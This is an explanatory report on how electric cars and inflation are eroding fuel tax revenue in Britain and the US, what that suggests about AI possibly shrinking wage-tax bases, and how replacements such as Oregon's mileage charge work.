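# Replacing tax revenue lost to automation: what the decline of fuel tax shows

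## Why would electric cars and AI pose the same kind of tax problem?

The revenue from a tax is its base multiplied by its rate. The base is what the government taxes, such as the litres of petrol that drivers buy, and the rate is how much it takes on each unit. Budget debates are mostly about rates because finance ministers can change them, but a new technology can shrink a base without anyone voting on it.

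This is now happening to fuel tax, which Britain calls fuel duty. It is a tax on each litre or gallon of petrol or diesel, and a fully electric car burns neither. As drivers switch, fuel sales fall, but people keep driving and the roads still need repair. Several governments have begun to charge drivers by distance instead.

Artificial intelligence could reduce revenue from wage taxes much as electric cars reduce revenue from fuel tax. Wage taxes here mean income tax on wages plus the social contributions or payroll taxes that workers and employers pay. If firms learn to produce the same goods and services with less paid labour, output will hold steady or grow while taxable wages shrink as a share of it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries raise more revenue from labour income than from any other source, and that AI may erode this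 base just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

### Rates, bases and what a technology can change

Britain's official forecasters at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) work out fuel duty by multiplying a rate by a base. The OBR (2025) starts from the total distance that vehicles will travel, takes off the part that electric ones will cover, applies an assumption about how much fuel an engine burns per kilometre, and multiplies the resulting litres by the duty rate. In short:

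fuel tax revenue = rate per litre × kilometres driven × share driven on petrol or diesel × litres per kilometre

Ministers directly set the rate of fuel duty, but not the amount of fuel drivers buy. A petrol car that covers 12,000 kilometres a year and burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres uses 840 litres. At 52.95 pence a litre, the main rate for 2025-26, its owner pays about £445 in duty. An owner who switches to an electric car and drives the same distance pays no fuel duty.

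A shrinking tax base doesn't cause this problem when the taxed activity is meant to disappear too. Britain is banning the sale of tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, and the OBR projects in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that tobacco duty will fall from 0.2 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to virtually nothing by 2075-76. With fuel duty, the government loses the revenue but still has roads to maintain.

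A tax of a fixed number of pence per litre also loses value each year as prices rise. The usual remedy is indexation, which means raising a tax rate automatically each year with prices or earnings (British documents say "uprating"). Britain's stated policy is to raise fuel duty each year with the retail prices index, but ministers have postponed or cancelled the rise fifteen years running. The US federal rate is not indexed and has not changed since 1993 (Jenn and Fleming, 2020, *Federal Road Charge Tax Administration Process*). Wage taxes are percentages, so they grow with wages without indexation, though governments still have to decide how fast the thresholds for paying them should rise.

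For wage taxes the sum looks like this:

wage tax revenue = effective tax rate on wages × labour share × national income

The effective tax rate is the tax people actually pay on a kind of income, divided by that income. Someone who earns £40,000 and pays £8,000 of tax on it faces an effective rate of 20 per cent, whatever the official brackets. The OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026), which also counts the taxes employers pay, reports that taxes took 35.1 per cent of the total cost of employing a single worker on average pay in 2025, on average across the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries.

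The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes mostly to profits and other returns on capital. In Britain it is about 55 per cent of GDP, and the OBR finds it has stayed broadly stable since the mid-1980s. In the United States it is about 57 per cent. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank that doubts AI will destroy the tax base, calculates that the US share has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent a year over 73 years.

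When a driver stops buying a litre of petrol, the government loses all the duty on it. It loses only part of the tax on a pound that moves out of wages, because that pound mostly becomes profit, which is also taxed, but at a lower rate. The OBR puts the average effective rate at 46 per cent on wages and salaries and 27 per cent on profits, so each pound that shifts from wages to profits costs the British Treasury about 19 pence.

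Even 19 pence may be too high. The 46 per cent seems to be all income tax and National Insurance (Britain's social contribution), about 18½ per cent of GDP, divided by wages and salaries, which are 40 per cent of GDP. Some income tax comes from pensioners, landlords and the self-employed, so the true rate on wages must be lower. The direction of the gap seems more certain than its size. According to *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025), people who live on wages alone generally face higher effective rates than people with some income from capital.

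### Why governments chose petrol

Brown (2001) describes in *Reconsider the Gas Tax* how property taxes and bonds paid for American roads until the number of cars grew rapidly in the 1910s. By 1922, building and maintaining highways and repaying highway bonds took 44 per cent of California's state spending. Oregon passed the first petrol tax in 1919, and within ten years every state had one.

Supporters of the fuel tax wanted to charge for use of the roads, and they knew that petrol was a stand-in for it. A vehicle that goes further, weighs more or travels faster burns more fuel, and engineers of the time linked the cost of roads to the same things. A charge on each mile would have been more exact, but nobody had a practical way of counting the miles. *Why Per-Mile Tolling Is a Better Highway User Fee than Fuel Taxes*, a policy paper that argues for going back to per-mile charges, concedes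 that in the twentieth century they would have meant building and staffing toll booths.

Petrol was also very easy to tax. States collected the tax from distributors, not from filling stations or motorists, and California's early administrative costs came to less than 0.4 per cent of the proceeds. Visitors paid as well, which mattered in the Rocky Mountain states, where out-of-state motorists did as much as half of all the driving. Motorists paid a few pennies at a time as part of the pump price, and often didn't know how much of that price was tax. Brown counts this among the tax's attractions for nervous legislators.

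The federal tax still works in much the same way. The Internal Revenue Service generally charges it as fuel leaves a bulk storage terminal. Jenn and Fleming compare the hundreds of terminals the agency has to monitor with the hundreds of millions of vehicles it would have to monitor under a mileage charge. To evade the fuel tax, a driver has to find fuel that wasn't taxed at a terminal, but evading a mileage charge might take only a false odometer reading.

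Drivers put up with the tax partly because it paid for roads. Earmarking means reserving a tax's revenue for one purpose, as Congress did in 1956 when it created the Highway Trust Fund and sent all federal petrol tax receipts there. In the early years, the oil industry and automobile clubs mostly supported the tax for this reason, and the clubs led the campaigns for it in Oregon and California.

Earmarking had won the clubs' support for the tax, but they turned against it when legislators found other uses for the money. Oregon's legislature came within one vote of spending a petrol tax increase on a world's fair, Maryland spent $75,000 on propagating oysters, and by 1932 states were diverting more than a tenth of the revenue, mostly to relief for the unemployed. The clubs began to fight for lower rates and for amendments to state constitutions that would forbid diversion.

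Fuel tax was not designed for cars that run without petrol. In 2001, Brown expected alternative-fuel vehicles to force governments to replace the tax, and hoped the replacement would be some kind of charge on road use.

### Why governments chose wages

Wages are easy to tax for much the same reasons. Employers know and record what they pay each worker, and can deduct the tax before paying them. Britain introduced this system, Pay As You Earn, in 1944, and income tax reached its peak share of government receipts, 37 per cent, in 1945-46. The war contributed a good deal to that peak, but income tax remained a mass tax afterwards, and National Insurance's share of receipts has since more than doubled.

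Employees also have few ways to reclassify their salary as another kind of income. Owners of closely held businesses have more choice, as the OECD notes, and can take their income in whichever form is taxed more lightly.

Wages, unlike litres of petrol, also roughly track what a person can afford to pay. Most working-age people live mainly on their pay, and a progressive income tax takes a larger fraction from higher earners. Korinek and Lockwood sum up the standard advice from economic theory as raising most revenue from labour earnings and broad taxes on consumption, while leaving untaxed the normal return on capital, which is the return an investor needs in order to invest at all. Taxing that return discourages people from building up capital. Taxing wages also discourages work, and the advice depends on labour being a large enough part of the economy to supply the revenue.

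Much of the revenue from taxes on labour is also earmarked, on a far larger scale than fuel tax, for pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. The working paper *Financing social protection in OECD countries* reports that earmarked revenue funds most social spending in many member countries. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) describes labour income as the main financing base for such spending in most countries. It says this base is under pressure from a shrinking working-age population and, potentially, from technologies that replace labour.

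When a tax is earmarked, a shortfall appears first in the fund that the tax supports. When fuel tax stopped covering American road spending, the Highway Trust Fund ran short, and Congress began to make up the difference from general revenue. A fall in wages would cause a similar shortfall in pension and health funds, but general revenue would be much less able to cover it, because a large part of that revenue comes from income tax on the same wages.

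Fuel taxes and taxes on wages both depend on a link that held for most of the twentieth century. Cars needed petrol, so taxing petrol was a way to tax driving. Production needed paid workers in fairly steady proportion, so taxing wages gave governments a share of a large and stable part of national income. Electric cars have broken the link between driving and petrol, but the link between production and paid work has held so far.

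### How much each tax raises

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the mix of taxes for 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member country. The table leaves out property taxes and a few small items.

| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | Personal income tax | Social contributions | Corporate income tax | VAT | Other taxes on goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
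| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| United Kingdom | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| Czechia | 9.7 | 45.5 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 8.4 |

Personal income tax and social contributions together make up 49 per cent of revenue on average. Denmark and Czechia split the two very differently but rely on much the same tax base.

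Not all of that 49 per cent comes from wages, because income tax also falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. The OECD divided income tax by source for 29 countries, and wages were the largest source in every one. They supplied 60 to 80 per cent of income tax in 15 countries and more than 80 per cent in nine. Adding 60 to 80 per cent of the average income tax share to social contributions gives wage taxes of roughly 40 to 45 per cent of all tax revenue. This figure is approximate because the self-employed pay some of the contributions.

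The US federal government is more exposed because it has no VAT to fall back on. Taxes on labour make up about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a 2026 brief by Wenger and two co-authors at the research organisation RAND.

Low- and middle-income countries, by contrast, raise more than half of their tax revenue, on average, from taxes on goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. If wages fell, these countries would lose more revenue through lower consumer spending than through payroll taxes.

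Fuel duty raises far less than income tax and National Insurance. The OBR expected it to bring in £24 billion in 2025-26, which is £835 per household, 1.9 per cent of government receipts and 0.8 per cent of national income. Those two taxes raise about 18½ per cent of GDP, more than twenty times as much. If their revenue fell by a twentieth, the Treasury would lose more than if it abolished fuel duty. Fuel tax can, however, provide most of the money for roads. In 2015 it supplied $36.7 billion of the $41.8 billion that went into the US Highway Trust Fund.

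The loss of fuel duty is also much further along than any loss of tax revenue caused by AI. The OBR includes this loss in its baseline projection, with fuel duty receipts close to zero some time after the mid-2040s. The same baseline holds the labour share steady, and the OBR shows a large fall caused by AI only as an illustration. Economists still disagree about whether AI will reduce the labour share at all.

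Governments have already watched one convenient tax base, fuel, shrink. They have put off raising the rate, tried charging by distance, and argued with drivers about cost and tracking. What does that experience show about wages, a much larger tax base that may one day shrink as well?

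## Why is fuel tax revenue falling?

Fuel tax revenue is under pressure for three reasons. Governments have left the rate per gallon or litre alone while other prices rose, engines burn less fuel on each mile, and a growing number of cars burn none at all. The formula in the previous section had four terms, but for most purposes three are enough:

fuel tax revenue = miles driven × fuel used per mile × tax rate

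An American who drives 11,000 miles a year in a car that gets 25 miles per gallon uses 440 gallons of gasoline and pays about $81 in federal fuel tax, at 18.4 cents a gallon. Over the same distance, a hybrid that gets 50 miles per gallon uses half the fuel, so its owner pays about $40, and the owner of an electric car pays no federal fuel tax.

The effect of inflation is harder to notice, because drivers pay the same tax per gallon while the money covers less road work. US consumer prices have more than doubled since Congress set the 18.4-cent rate in 1993. If the rate had kept up with prices, it would have reached about 41 cents by 2025.

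| Car driven 11,000 miles a year | Gallons bought | Federal tax at 18.4 cents | Federal tax at 41 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol car, 25 miles per gallon | 440 | $81 | $180 |
| Hybrid, 50 miles per gallon | 220 | $40 | $90 |
| Electric car | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The frozen tax rate costs the government about $100 a year on an ordinary petrol car, which is more than the $81 it loses when the owner switches to an electric one. If Congress had indexed the rate in 1993, each switch would now cost the government $180 a year.

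### Britain's frozen rate

Under Britain's fuel duty escalator, the rate was due to rise every year until 2014-15 by retail price inflation plus a penny a litre. Ministers scrapped the escalator in the 2011 Budget, cut the rate by a penny, and planned to raise the rate in line with inflation instead.

According to the OBR, ministers postponed the rise planned for April 2011 to January 2012, then August 2012, then January 2013, and then cancelled it. After that, they cancelled most of the annual rises outright. In spring 2022, with oil prices high after Russia invaded Ukraine, they also cut the rate by 5 pence. The cut was meant to last twelve months but is still in force.

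The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, puts the cumulative cost of the freezes and the 5p cut at £139 billion by 2027-28. That averages about £8 billion a year, or a third of what the duty now raises. The estimate compares actual rates with a rate that follows the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than the consumer prices index, so a comparison with consumer prices would give a smaller but still large figure.

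The freezes have also made the official forecasts too high. Parliament requires the OBR to assume that ministers will carry out their stated plans, so each forecast has included a rate rise that ministers then cancelled. Under current plans the rate will rise from 52.95 pence to 60.59 pence a litre on 1 July 2027. The OBR calculates that if the rate stays at 52.95 pence, receipts will fall short of its latest forecast by an average of £4 billion a year up to 2031-32.

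### America's trust fund

American fuel tax is earmarked for the Highway Trust Fund, so the gap between the tax and the cost of roads is easy to measure. Fuel taxes supplied 82 per cent of the fund's revenue between 2015 and 2024, including 58 per cent from the petrol tax alone (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Most of the rest comes from taxes on lorries and their tyres.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026) shows that the Highway Trust Fund took in $44.2 billion in taxes in fiscal 2025 and paid out $74.8 billion. The fund could spend more than it collected only because Congress has been transferring general revenue to it since 2008. The infrastructure law of 2021 alone authorised $118 billion of these transfers, American Courant reports.

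That money is running out. The Congressional Budget Office expects the fund's public transport account to be empty before fiscal 2027 ends in September 2027, and its highway account a year later. The law doesn't allow the fund to go into debt. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that calls the transfers bailouts, points out that without another transfer, spending would have to drop to match revenue from fiscal 2028. The budget office projects that in 2029 the highway account will receive about $43 billion, against planned spending of $67 billion, so roughly a third of the spending would have to be cut.

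Nobody in Congress seems to be planning for that. The House's highway bill would need a transfer of about $150 billion from the general fund to last through 2031, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031*. Congress has meanwhile extended existing programmes until 11 December 2026, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) from APTA, the public transport industry's trade association. All but 4.3 cents of the federal fuel tax is due to expire in September 2028, though the forecasters assume that Congress will renew it.

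Indexing fuel taxes to consumer prices since 1993 would probably have closed the Highway Trust Fund's gap if drivers and Congress had not changed their behavior. Fuel taxes bring the fund roughly $36 billion a year, and an indexed rate would be 2.2 times as high. With the same fuel purchases, that would have added about $44 billion in 2025, compared with a gap of $31 billion. But drivers would have bought somewhat less fuel, and Congress might have spent the extra money on more roads, so the fund could still have ended up short.

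### Are electric cars the main cause so far?

People often attribute the fall in fuel tax revenue to electric cars, or at least to cleaner cars. Duyshart's article for the National Association of Counties, *New CBO projection shows Highway Trust Fund status continues to worsen*, attributes the Highway Trust Fund's decline to falling petrol tax revenue, and that fall to more efficient vehicles and electric cars.

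But the projection that the article describes shows receipts growing. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Week of February 9, 2026* (2026) reports that the budget office expects the fund's tax receipts to grow by an average of 1.1 per cent a year over the next decade. Petrol tax revenue should grow slightly too, according to ARTBA, the road builders' trade association. With a fixed rate per gallon, revenue can grow only if drivers buy more gallons. So if these forecasts are right, the tax will lose value entirely because the rate is frozen while prices rise.

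A year earlier, the budget office had a very different forecast. It expected annual revenue to peak at $44.2 billion in 2026 and fall to just under $38 billion by 2035, because it assumed that the Biden administration's support for electric cars would continue, as Transportation for America (2026), a campaign group, explains. Since then the federal government has ended the $7,500 tax credit for buying an electric car and loosened its emissions rules. Electric cars could well become the main cause of falling fuel tax revenue in the United States, but when that happens depends a great deal on who is president.

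Electric cars can't be the main cause in Britain, because the fall began long before they were common. The Office for Budget Responsibility noted in 2023 that fuel duty had been falling as a share of GDP since 1998-99. As late as 2017-18, only 0.5 per cent of new cars were electric, and an even smaller share of all cars on the road. In a 2022 analysis, the Office described the effects of hybrids and more efficient petrol and diesel cars on receipts as modest, which suggests that they don't explain much of the fall either. The remaining causes are the rate of duty and the fact that people don't drive much more as the economy grows, so a tax on driving tends to shrink relative to GDP even if prices are stable.

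Electric cars have become much more common since 2017-18, but a rough estimate suggests they still reduce revenue less than the lower duty rate does. The same 2022 analysis expected electric cars to make up only 8.7 per cent of cars on the road by 2025, even though it assumed they would be 59 per cent of new cars by 2026-27. Vans and lorries pay about a third of fuel duty, so if 8.7 per cent of cars had become electric, the Treasury would have lost about £1.5 billion a year. The 5p cut in the rate loses it about £2.3 billion a year, before counting any of the cancelled rises. Actual sales of electric cars have been slower than the 2022 analysis assumed, which makes the loss from them smaller, but electric cars are newer than average and newer cars tend to be driven further, which makes it larger.

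Fuel tax revenue depends on all the cars on the road, and a car stays in use for well over a decade, so a rise in electric car sales takes years to have its full effect on revenue. When the OBR raised its assumption for the electric share of new car sales in 2026-27 from 29 to 59 per cent, its forecast of fuel duty for that year fell by only £1.4 billion, or 4.4 per cent.

### When electric cars take over

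Because cars are replaced slowly, the loss is also hard to stop once it builds up. In October the OBR forecast that fuel duty would rise from £24 billion in 2026-27 to a peak of £27 billion in 2028-29, then fall by about £2.1 billion by 2031-32. The rise depends on ministers raising the rate in 2027 as planned. After the peak, the growing number of electric cars reduces revenue each year by more than higher rates add, even if every planned increase goes ahead. As a share of GDP, the duty is forecast to fall from 0.8 per cent now to 0.6 per cent in 2031-32.

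The OBR projects that fuel duty revenue will then fall steeply, to only 0.1 per cent of GDP by about 2045-46, because government policy is for all new cars and vans to be zero-emission by 2035 and all new heavy lorries by 2040. If ministers never raise the rate again, revenue reaches that level around 2042-43. The difference is only three years because a higher rate brings in little extra money once few litres are left to tax. A new mileage charge on electric cars, due in 2028, should make up about a quarter of the loss.

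Britain will lose some VAT as well. VAT on petrol and diesel for cars raised about £6.2 billion in 2025-26, and the OBR expects more than half of this, measured as a share of GDP, to disappear over the next fifty years. The loss is only partial because drivers who no longer buy petrol will spend the money on other things, some of which carry VAT.

These projections could be wrong by several years in either direction, because sales of electric cars have proved difficult to forecast. The OBR raised its assumptions sharply in March 2022 after sales were repeatedly higher than it had forecast. By November 2023 it had cut its forecast for 2027 from 67 per cent of new cars to 38 per cent, after growth slowed and the government set sales targets that manufacturers seemed unlikely to exceed. The OBR estimated that the cut added about £0.7 billion a year to its fuel duty forecast. Under both forecasts,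 petrol and diesel would still eventually disappear from the roads.

Norway has gone furthest in switching to electric cars. They made up 51.6 per cent of new car sales there in 2020, according to figures the OBR collected, and about 65 per cent in 2021. For many years Norway charged electric cars neither VAT nor the heavy purchase tax it puts on other new cars, so each one sold reduced tax revenue at the time of sale and fuel tax revenue every year afterwards.

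This makes Norway a poor guide to how much fuel tax other countries will lose, because much of its loss came from exemptions it chose to grant. But its experience does suggest that a government that subsidises electric cars through the tax system will lose revenue sooner than its fuel sales would indicate. Britain did this on a smaller scale by exempting electric cars from vehicle excise duty, the annual tax on owning a car, until April 2025.

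### The oil shock of 2026

Higher petrol prices have given governments a new reason to cut fuel taxes this year. American and Israeli forces began military operations against Iran in February 2026, and Iran's response disrupted oil supplies from the Persian Gulf. By 23 September the average American petrol price was over $1.30 a gallon higher than a year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Federal Gas Tax* (2026).

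Several US states responded to high fuel prices by suspending or cutting their fuel taxes. In March, Georgia stopped collecting its taxes of 33.3 cents a gallon on petrol and 37.3 cents on diesel, and its governor later extended the suspension to 3 June, according to Land Line's *States slash fuel taxes as gas and diesel prices hammer drivers*. Indiana suspended its 7 per cent tax on fuel purchases for 30 days, which NOTUS's *Red States Are Pausing Their Gas Taxes* says would save residents about $50 million. Kentucky and Utah lowered their rates, PBS reports.

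Members of Congress also wanted to suspend the federal tax, and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to do so until 1 October. President Trump said in May that he was considering a suspension, which would have been the first ever (Fortune, 2026). Congress hadn't passed one by mid-October. The congressional bills would have replaced the trust fund's lost money with general revenue, so the roads budget would not have shrunk and taxpayers in general would have paid for the cheaper fuel.

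A suspension wouldn't have helped drivers much anyway. Even if sellers had passed on all 18.4 cents, it would have offset about a seventh of the $1.30 increase. The driver in the earlier example would have saved less than $7 of the nearly $50 a month that the increase added to their petrol bill.

Britain still had a fuel tax cut in place from the last oil shock, so ministers extended it. Under the November 2025 Budget, the 5p cut was due to be removed in three steps between September 2026 and March 2027. In May the government put this off until January 2027, and in October it put it off again until July, in a Budget that Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) describes as focused on keeping energy bills low. The cut was meant to last twelve months, but ministers have now delayed its end five times. The OBR estimates that the latest fuel duty decisions will cost £0.6 billion in 2026-27 and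 £0.8 billion in 2027-28.

Ministers are reluctant to raise fuel duty because doing so looks cruel when oil is expensive, and when oil gets cheaper, ending a tax cut still raises the price at the pump. An automatic rise was supposed to take the decision away from them, but they can cancel it. Cancelling it saves drivers money immediately, while the cost to the budget is spread over many years.

In a Bloomberg column, *We'll Miss Gasoline Taxes When They're Gone*, Fox (2026) notes that several European countries cut fuel taxes as American states did, and argues that the cuts make the oil crisis worse. High prices lead people to use less of a scarce fuel, and a tax cut weakens that effect. But many people can't drive less at short notice, and high prices hit poorer drivers hardest. A government could instead help them with a cash payment, without lowering the price of fuel.

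The oil price shock reduces revenue even where governments leave the tax rate alone. The Treasury collects no more fuel duty when the price of oil goes up, and it collects less if people respond by driving less. The OBR expects fuel duty to raise £0.6 billion less in 2026-27 than in the year before, mostly for this reason. Drivers can drive more again when petrol gets cheaper, but some will have bought electric cars by then. The OBR thinks expensive fuel is already speeding up the switch, and it has raised its forecast of revenue from the mileage charge on electric cars.

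## What can replace fuel tax, and how does a mileage charge work?

A government that wants electric car drivers to help pay for roads needs to tax something other than fuel. It can charge for the car itself, its weight, the electricity it uses, its trips on particular roads, or the distance it travels.

| Option | What it measures | Who collects it | How drivers can avoid it | Does it track road use? |
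|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat annual fee | Ownership | Vehicle registration office | Registering the car elsewhere | No |
| Charging tax | Electricity bought at public chargers | Utility or charging company | Charging at home | Partly |
| Weight fee | Weight of the car | Vehicle registration office | Buying a lighter car | Only when combined with distance |
| Tolls | Trips on certain roads | Toll authority | Taking another road | Yes, on those roads |
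| Mileage charge | Miles driven | State agency or its contractors | Under-reporting miles | Yes |

### Flat fees, charging taxes, weight fees and tolls

Most American states have started with a flat fee, because they can add it to the registration bill they already send every car owner. Forty-one states have special registration fees for electric cars, hybrids or other alternative-fuel vehicles, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Alternatives to the Gas Tax to Generate Revenue for Transportation Infrastructure*. The fees on electric cars range from $50 to $290. Whalen's *Washington state charge fee to drivers with fuel-efficient cars* (2026) reports that Washington will spend the revenue from its new fee on highways. Congress is considering the first federal fee, $130 a year on electric cars, according to Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee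 for electric vehicles* (2026).

A flat fee costs someone who drives 3,000 miles a year as much as someone who drives 30,000. The proposed federal fee of $130 a year is also high compared with what other drivers pay in federal fuel tax. The owner of a petrol car that gets 25 miles per gallon would have to drive nearly 17,700 miles in a year to pay that much. *Evaluating Federal Electric Vehicle Fee Equity and Highway Trust Fund Revenue* (Nelson and Rowangould, 2026) compared the fee with mileage data for every vehicle in Vermont and found that 80 per cent of petrol and diesel owners pay less than $130 in federal fuel tax, rising to 86 per cent in urban areas. It also found that the fee would recover little of the lost revenue.

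Virginia ties its flat fee more closely to the fuel tax that a car avoids. Mooberry (2026), in *Fiscal impacts of Oregon, Virginia, and Utah Road Usage Charge*, gives the formula, which amounts to:

fee = 85% × fuel tax rate × 11,600 miles × (1/23.7 − 1/the car's miles per gallon)

The first fraction is the fuel a baseline car burns per mile, and the second is the fuel the owner's car burns per mile, which is zero for an electric car. In 2025-26 the fee was $131.88 for an electric car and $6.86 for a car that gets 25 miles per gallon (Hoskins, Letzelter and Unruh 2026, *Mileage-Based User Fees*). But the formula assumes that every owner drives 11,600 miles, so it still overcharges people who drive less.

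A tax on charging is more like fuel tax, since people who drive further buy more electricity. Iowa collects 2.6 cents on each kilowatt-hour sold at chargers outside homes, and Oklahoma collects 3 cents. But according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, over 85 per cent of charging happens at home, where the state would need a separate meter for the car to tax it.

Suppose an electric car travels 3.5 miles on a kilowatt-hour and covers 11,000 miles a year. Oklahoma's rate would raise about $94 a year if it applied to all the electricity the car used. If the owner does 85 per cent of the charging at home, the state gets $14. A driver in a flat with nowhere to plug in pays the full $94.

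Delaware, Michigan, Montana and Oklahoma base their fees for electric or hybrid cars partly on weight. Heavier vehicles do more damage to roads, but the differences among private cars are too small to matter much. In *Rate-setting and Impact Analysis for the Vermont Mileage-based User Fee*, a study for Vermont's transport agency, Nelson and Rowangould (2026) advise against varying a mileage charge by weight for vehicles between about 2,700 and 6,500 pounds. Weight matters more for lorries. Since 1947 Oregon has taxed vehicles over 26,000 pounds on both weight and miles driven, which matches the charge to the damage better than either would alone.

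Tolls can be the most precise of the five, because the operator knows which road a driver used and can charge more at busy times. But nobody tolls every residential street, and a toll on one road moves some traffic onto nearby roads. States mostly use tolls for motorways, bridges and congested city centres. The law that will make Oregon's mileage charge compulsory also repealed a toll programme for two interstate highways around Portland.

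### How a mileage charge works

Oregon has run a small voluntary mileage charge called OReGO since 2015. From July 2027, a 2025 law will require owners of electric cars already on the road to join a road-charging scheme when they renew their registration. New electric cars follow in January 2028 and hybrids in July 2028. Vermont plans a simpler charge for fully electric cars, starting no earlier than January 2027.

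**Recording the distance.** Oregon drivers choose one of three ways to record their mileage, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Oregon's Road Usage Charge Program* (2026). They can photograph the odometer, let the car send its mileage over its own data link, or plug in a small device that counts miles. Some plug-in devices use satellite positioning, the only one of these methods that can separate miles driven in Oregon from miles driven in other states. Satellite positioning also worries people who don't want anyone to know where they drive. Vermont will use the odometer reading that a mechanic already takes at each car's annual inspection.

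An odometer doesn't record where the miles were driven, which matters more in Vermont than in Hawaii, where drivers can't easily leave the state by car. Oregon drivers without satellite positioning can claim back their out-of-state miles on an annual form. The state relies on them to be honest, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *FAQ*.

**Reporting.** Drivers in Oregon open an account with a private company instead of dealing directly with the state. The company collects their mileage, handles payments and tells the state only the total miles for each vehicle.

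**Billing.** The company sends an invoice every month or quarter at 2 cents a mile. The law sets this rate at 5 per cent of the state fuel tax of 40 cents a gallon, so the owner of an electric car pays as much per mile as the owner of a petrol car that gets 20 miles per gallon. The average petrol car gets about 25. Its owner pays $16 in state fuel tax for 1,000 miles, while the owner of an electric car will pay $20, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Sustainable Transportation Funding* (2026).

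**Credit for fuel tax.** Hybrid drivers also buy petrol, so the company uses their mileage and the car's official efficiency rating to estimate the fuel tax they have already paid, and subtracts it from the mileage charge. A hybrid that gets 50 miles per gallon uses 20 gallons over 1,000 miles, on which the driver has paid $8 in fuel tax, so the invoice falls from $20 to $12. The estimate is harder for plug-in hybrids, because the fuel they burn depends on how often their owners plug them in. Oregon delayed the start date for hybrids partly to work out a method for plug-ins.

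Oregon's credit can cancel the mileage charge but never exceeds it. Nelson and Rowangould propose that Vermont also refund any excess fuel tax if it extends its mileage charge to all cars. Vermont would keep its fuel tax so that visitors still pay, and each year it would bill or refund residents for the difference between the mileage charge and the fuel tax they had paid. At 1.4 cents a mile, the charge for 10,000 miles would be $140. A resident whose car gets 26 miles per gallon would already have paid about $123 in fuel tax and would owe the remaining $17. A resident whose pickup truck used enough fuel to bring the tax above $140 would get a refund.

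**Checking and enforcement.** Oregon will enrol cars when owners register them, which makes it easier to spot those without an account. By June 2026 the department had finished designing its compliance procedures for enrolment, payment and mileage reporting. *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation* (Morse-Miller, 2025) budgets for two compliance specialists and one analyst to audit the private companies. That seems like too few staff for a charge that should cover more than 580,000 vehicles by 2031.

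Annual inspections are a cheap way to check mileage, because an odometer reading lower than last year's would stand out. In a state without them, a driver could send an altered photograph or unplug the device for a week, and the state would need an independent odometer reading to detect it.

### What it costs to collect

Fuel tax is cheap to collect because only a few companies pay it. The usual estimate of the cost is about 1 per cent of revenue, but Reason Foundation's *Dispelling the Myths* puts it at 3 to 5 per cent. That figure is probably at the high end, since the foundation favours tolls and mileage charges.

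Some of the other figures below come from the Reason Foundation's *Collection costs are a major barrier to mileage-based user fee implementation*. Others come from *Program Administration Cost* (2023), a guide from NCHRP, a research programme that American state transport departments fund.

| Charge | Cost of collection, % of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax | 3 to 5 | Reason Foundation |
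| Electronic tolls, well managed | 3 to 5 | Reason Foundation |
| Charging taxes, some states | 10 to 12 | California Assembly Transportation Committee |
| Oregon's weight and distance tax on lorries | under 8 | NCHRP |
| New Zealand's mileage charge, 2019 | 1.2 | NCHRP |
| Hawaii, odometer readings at inspections (estimate) | 2 to 4 | NCHRP |
| Hawaii, private account managers (estimate) | 15 to 25 | NCHRP |
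| Oregon's voluntary charge | 40, plus the department's own costs | NCHRP |

New Zealand's figure is the only one from a mature, large-scale mileage charge. It includes heavy vehicles, which probably lowers collection costs as a share of revenue, because each one pays far more than a car but its account costs about the same to run. The Hawaiian estimates compare different designs for one state and suggest that the choice of method affects costs more than the decision to charge by the mile does.

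An account costs about the same to run whether the car covers 50 miles a year or 50,000, and each car brings in little revenue. Utah estimated that its voluntary mileage charge cost $50 to $100 per vehicle each year to run, and in 2025 no driver there could owe more than $143.25. Nelson and Rowangould therefore recommend that Vermont recover administrative costs through the registration or inspection fee instead of raising the rate per mile.

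Oregon's costs should fall as a share of revenue once the charge is compulsory. The voluntary programme had only 1,160 vehicles in June 2026, so it spread its fixed costs over very few drivers. From July 2030 the law will cap the private companies' share at 10 per cent of what they collect. Morse-Miller estimates that the state will also spend about $6.3 million on staff, computer systems and public outreach in the two-year budget for 2027-29. The charge should bring in about $67 million over that period, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Large Corporate Fleets, Amazon, Exempt from Oregon's New EV Road Fees* (2026), so these items alone would take about 9 per cent of revenue.

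### Oregon's choice between 2 cents a mile and $340 a year

From 2027, Oregon's drivers won't have to count their miles. They can pay a flat $340 a year instead. At 2 cents a mile the two cost the same at 17,000 miles:

$340 ÷ $0.02 = 17,000 miles

Some accounts of the law give a rate of 2.3 cents a mile, which would put the break-even point at about 14,800 miles. That rate depended on a plan to raise the fuel tax from 40 to 46 cents a gallon (Fortune, 2025). Voters rejected most of the law's tax and fee increases in a May 2026 referendum, but the mileage charge wasn't on the ballot and will go ahead, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *House Bill 3991*.

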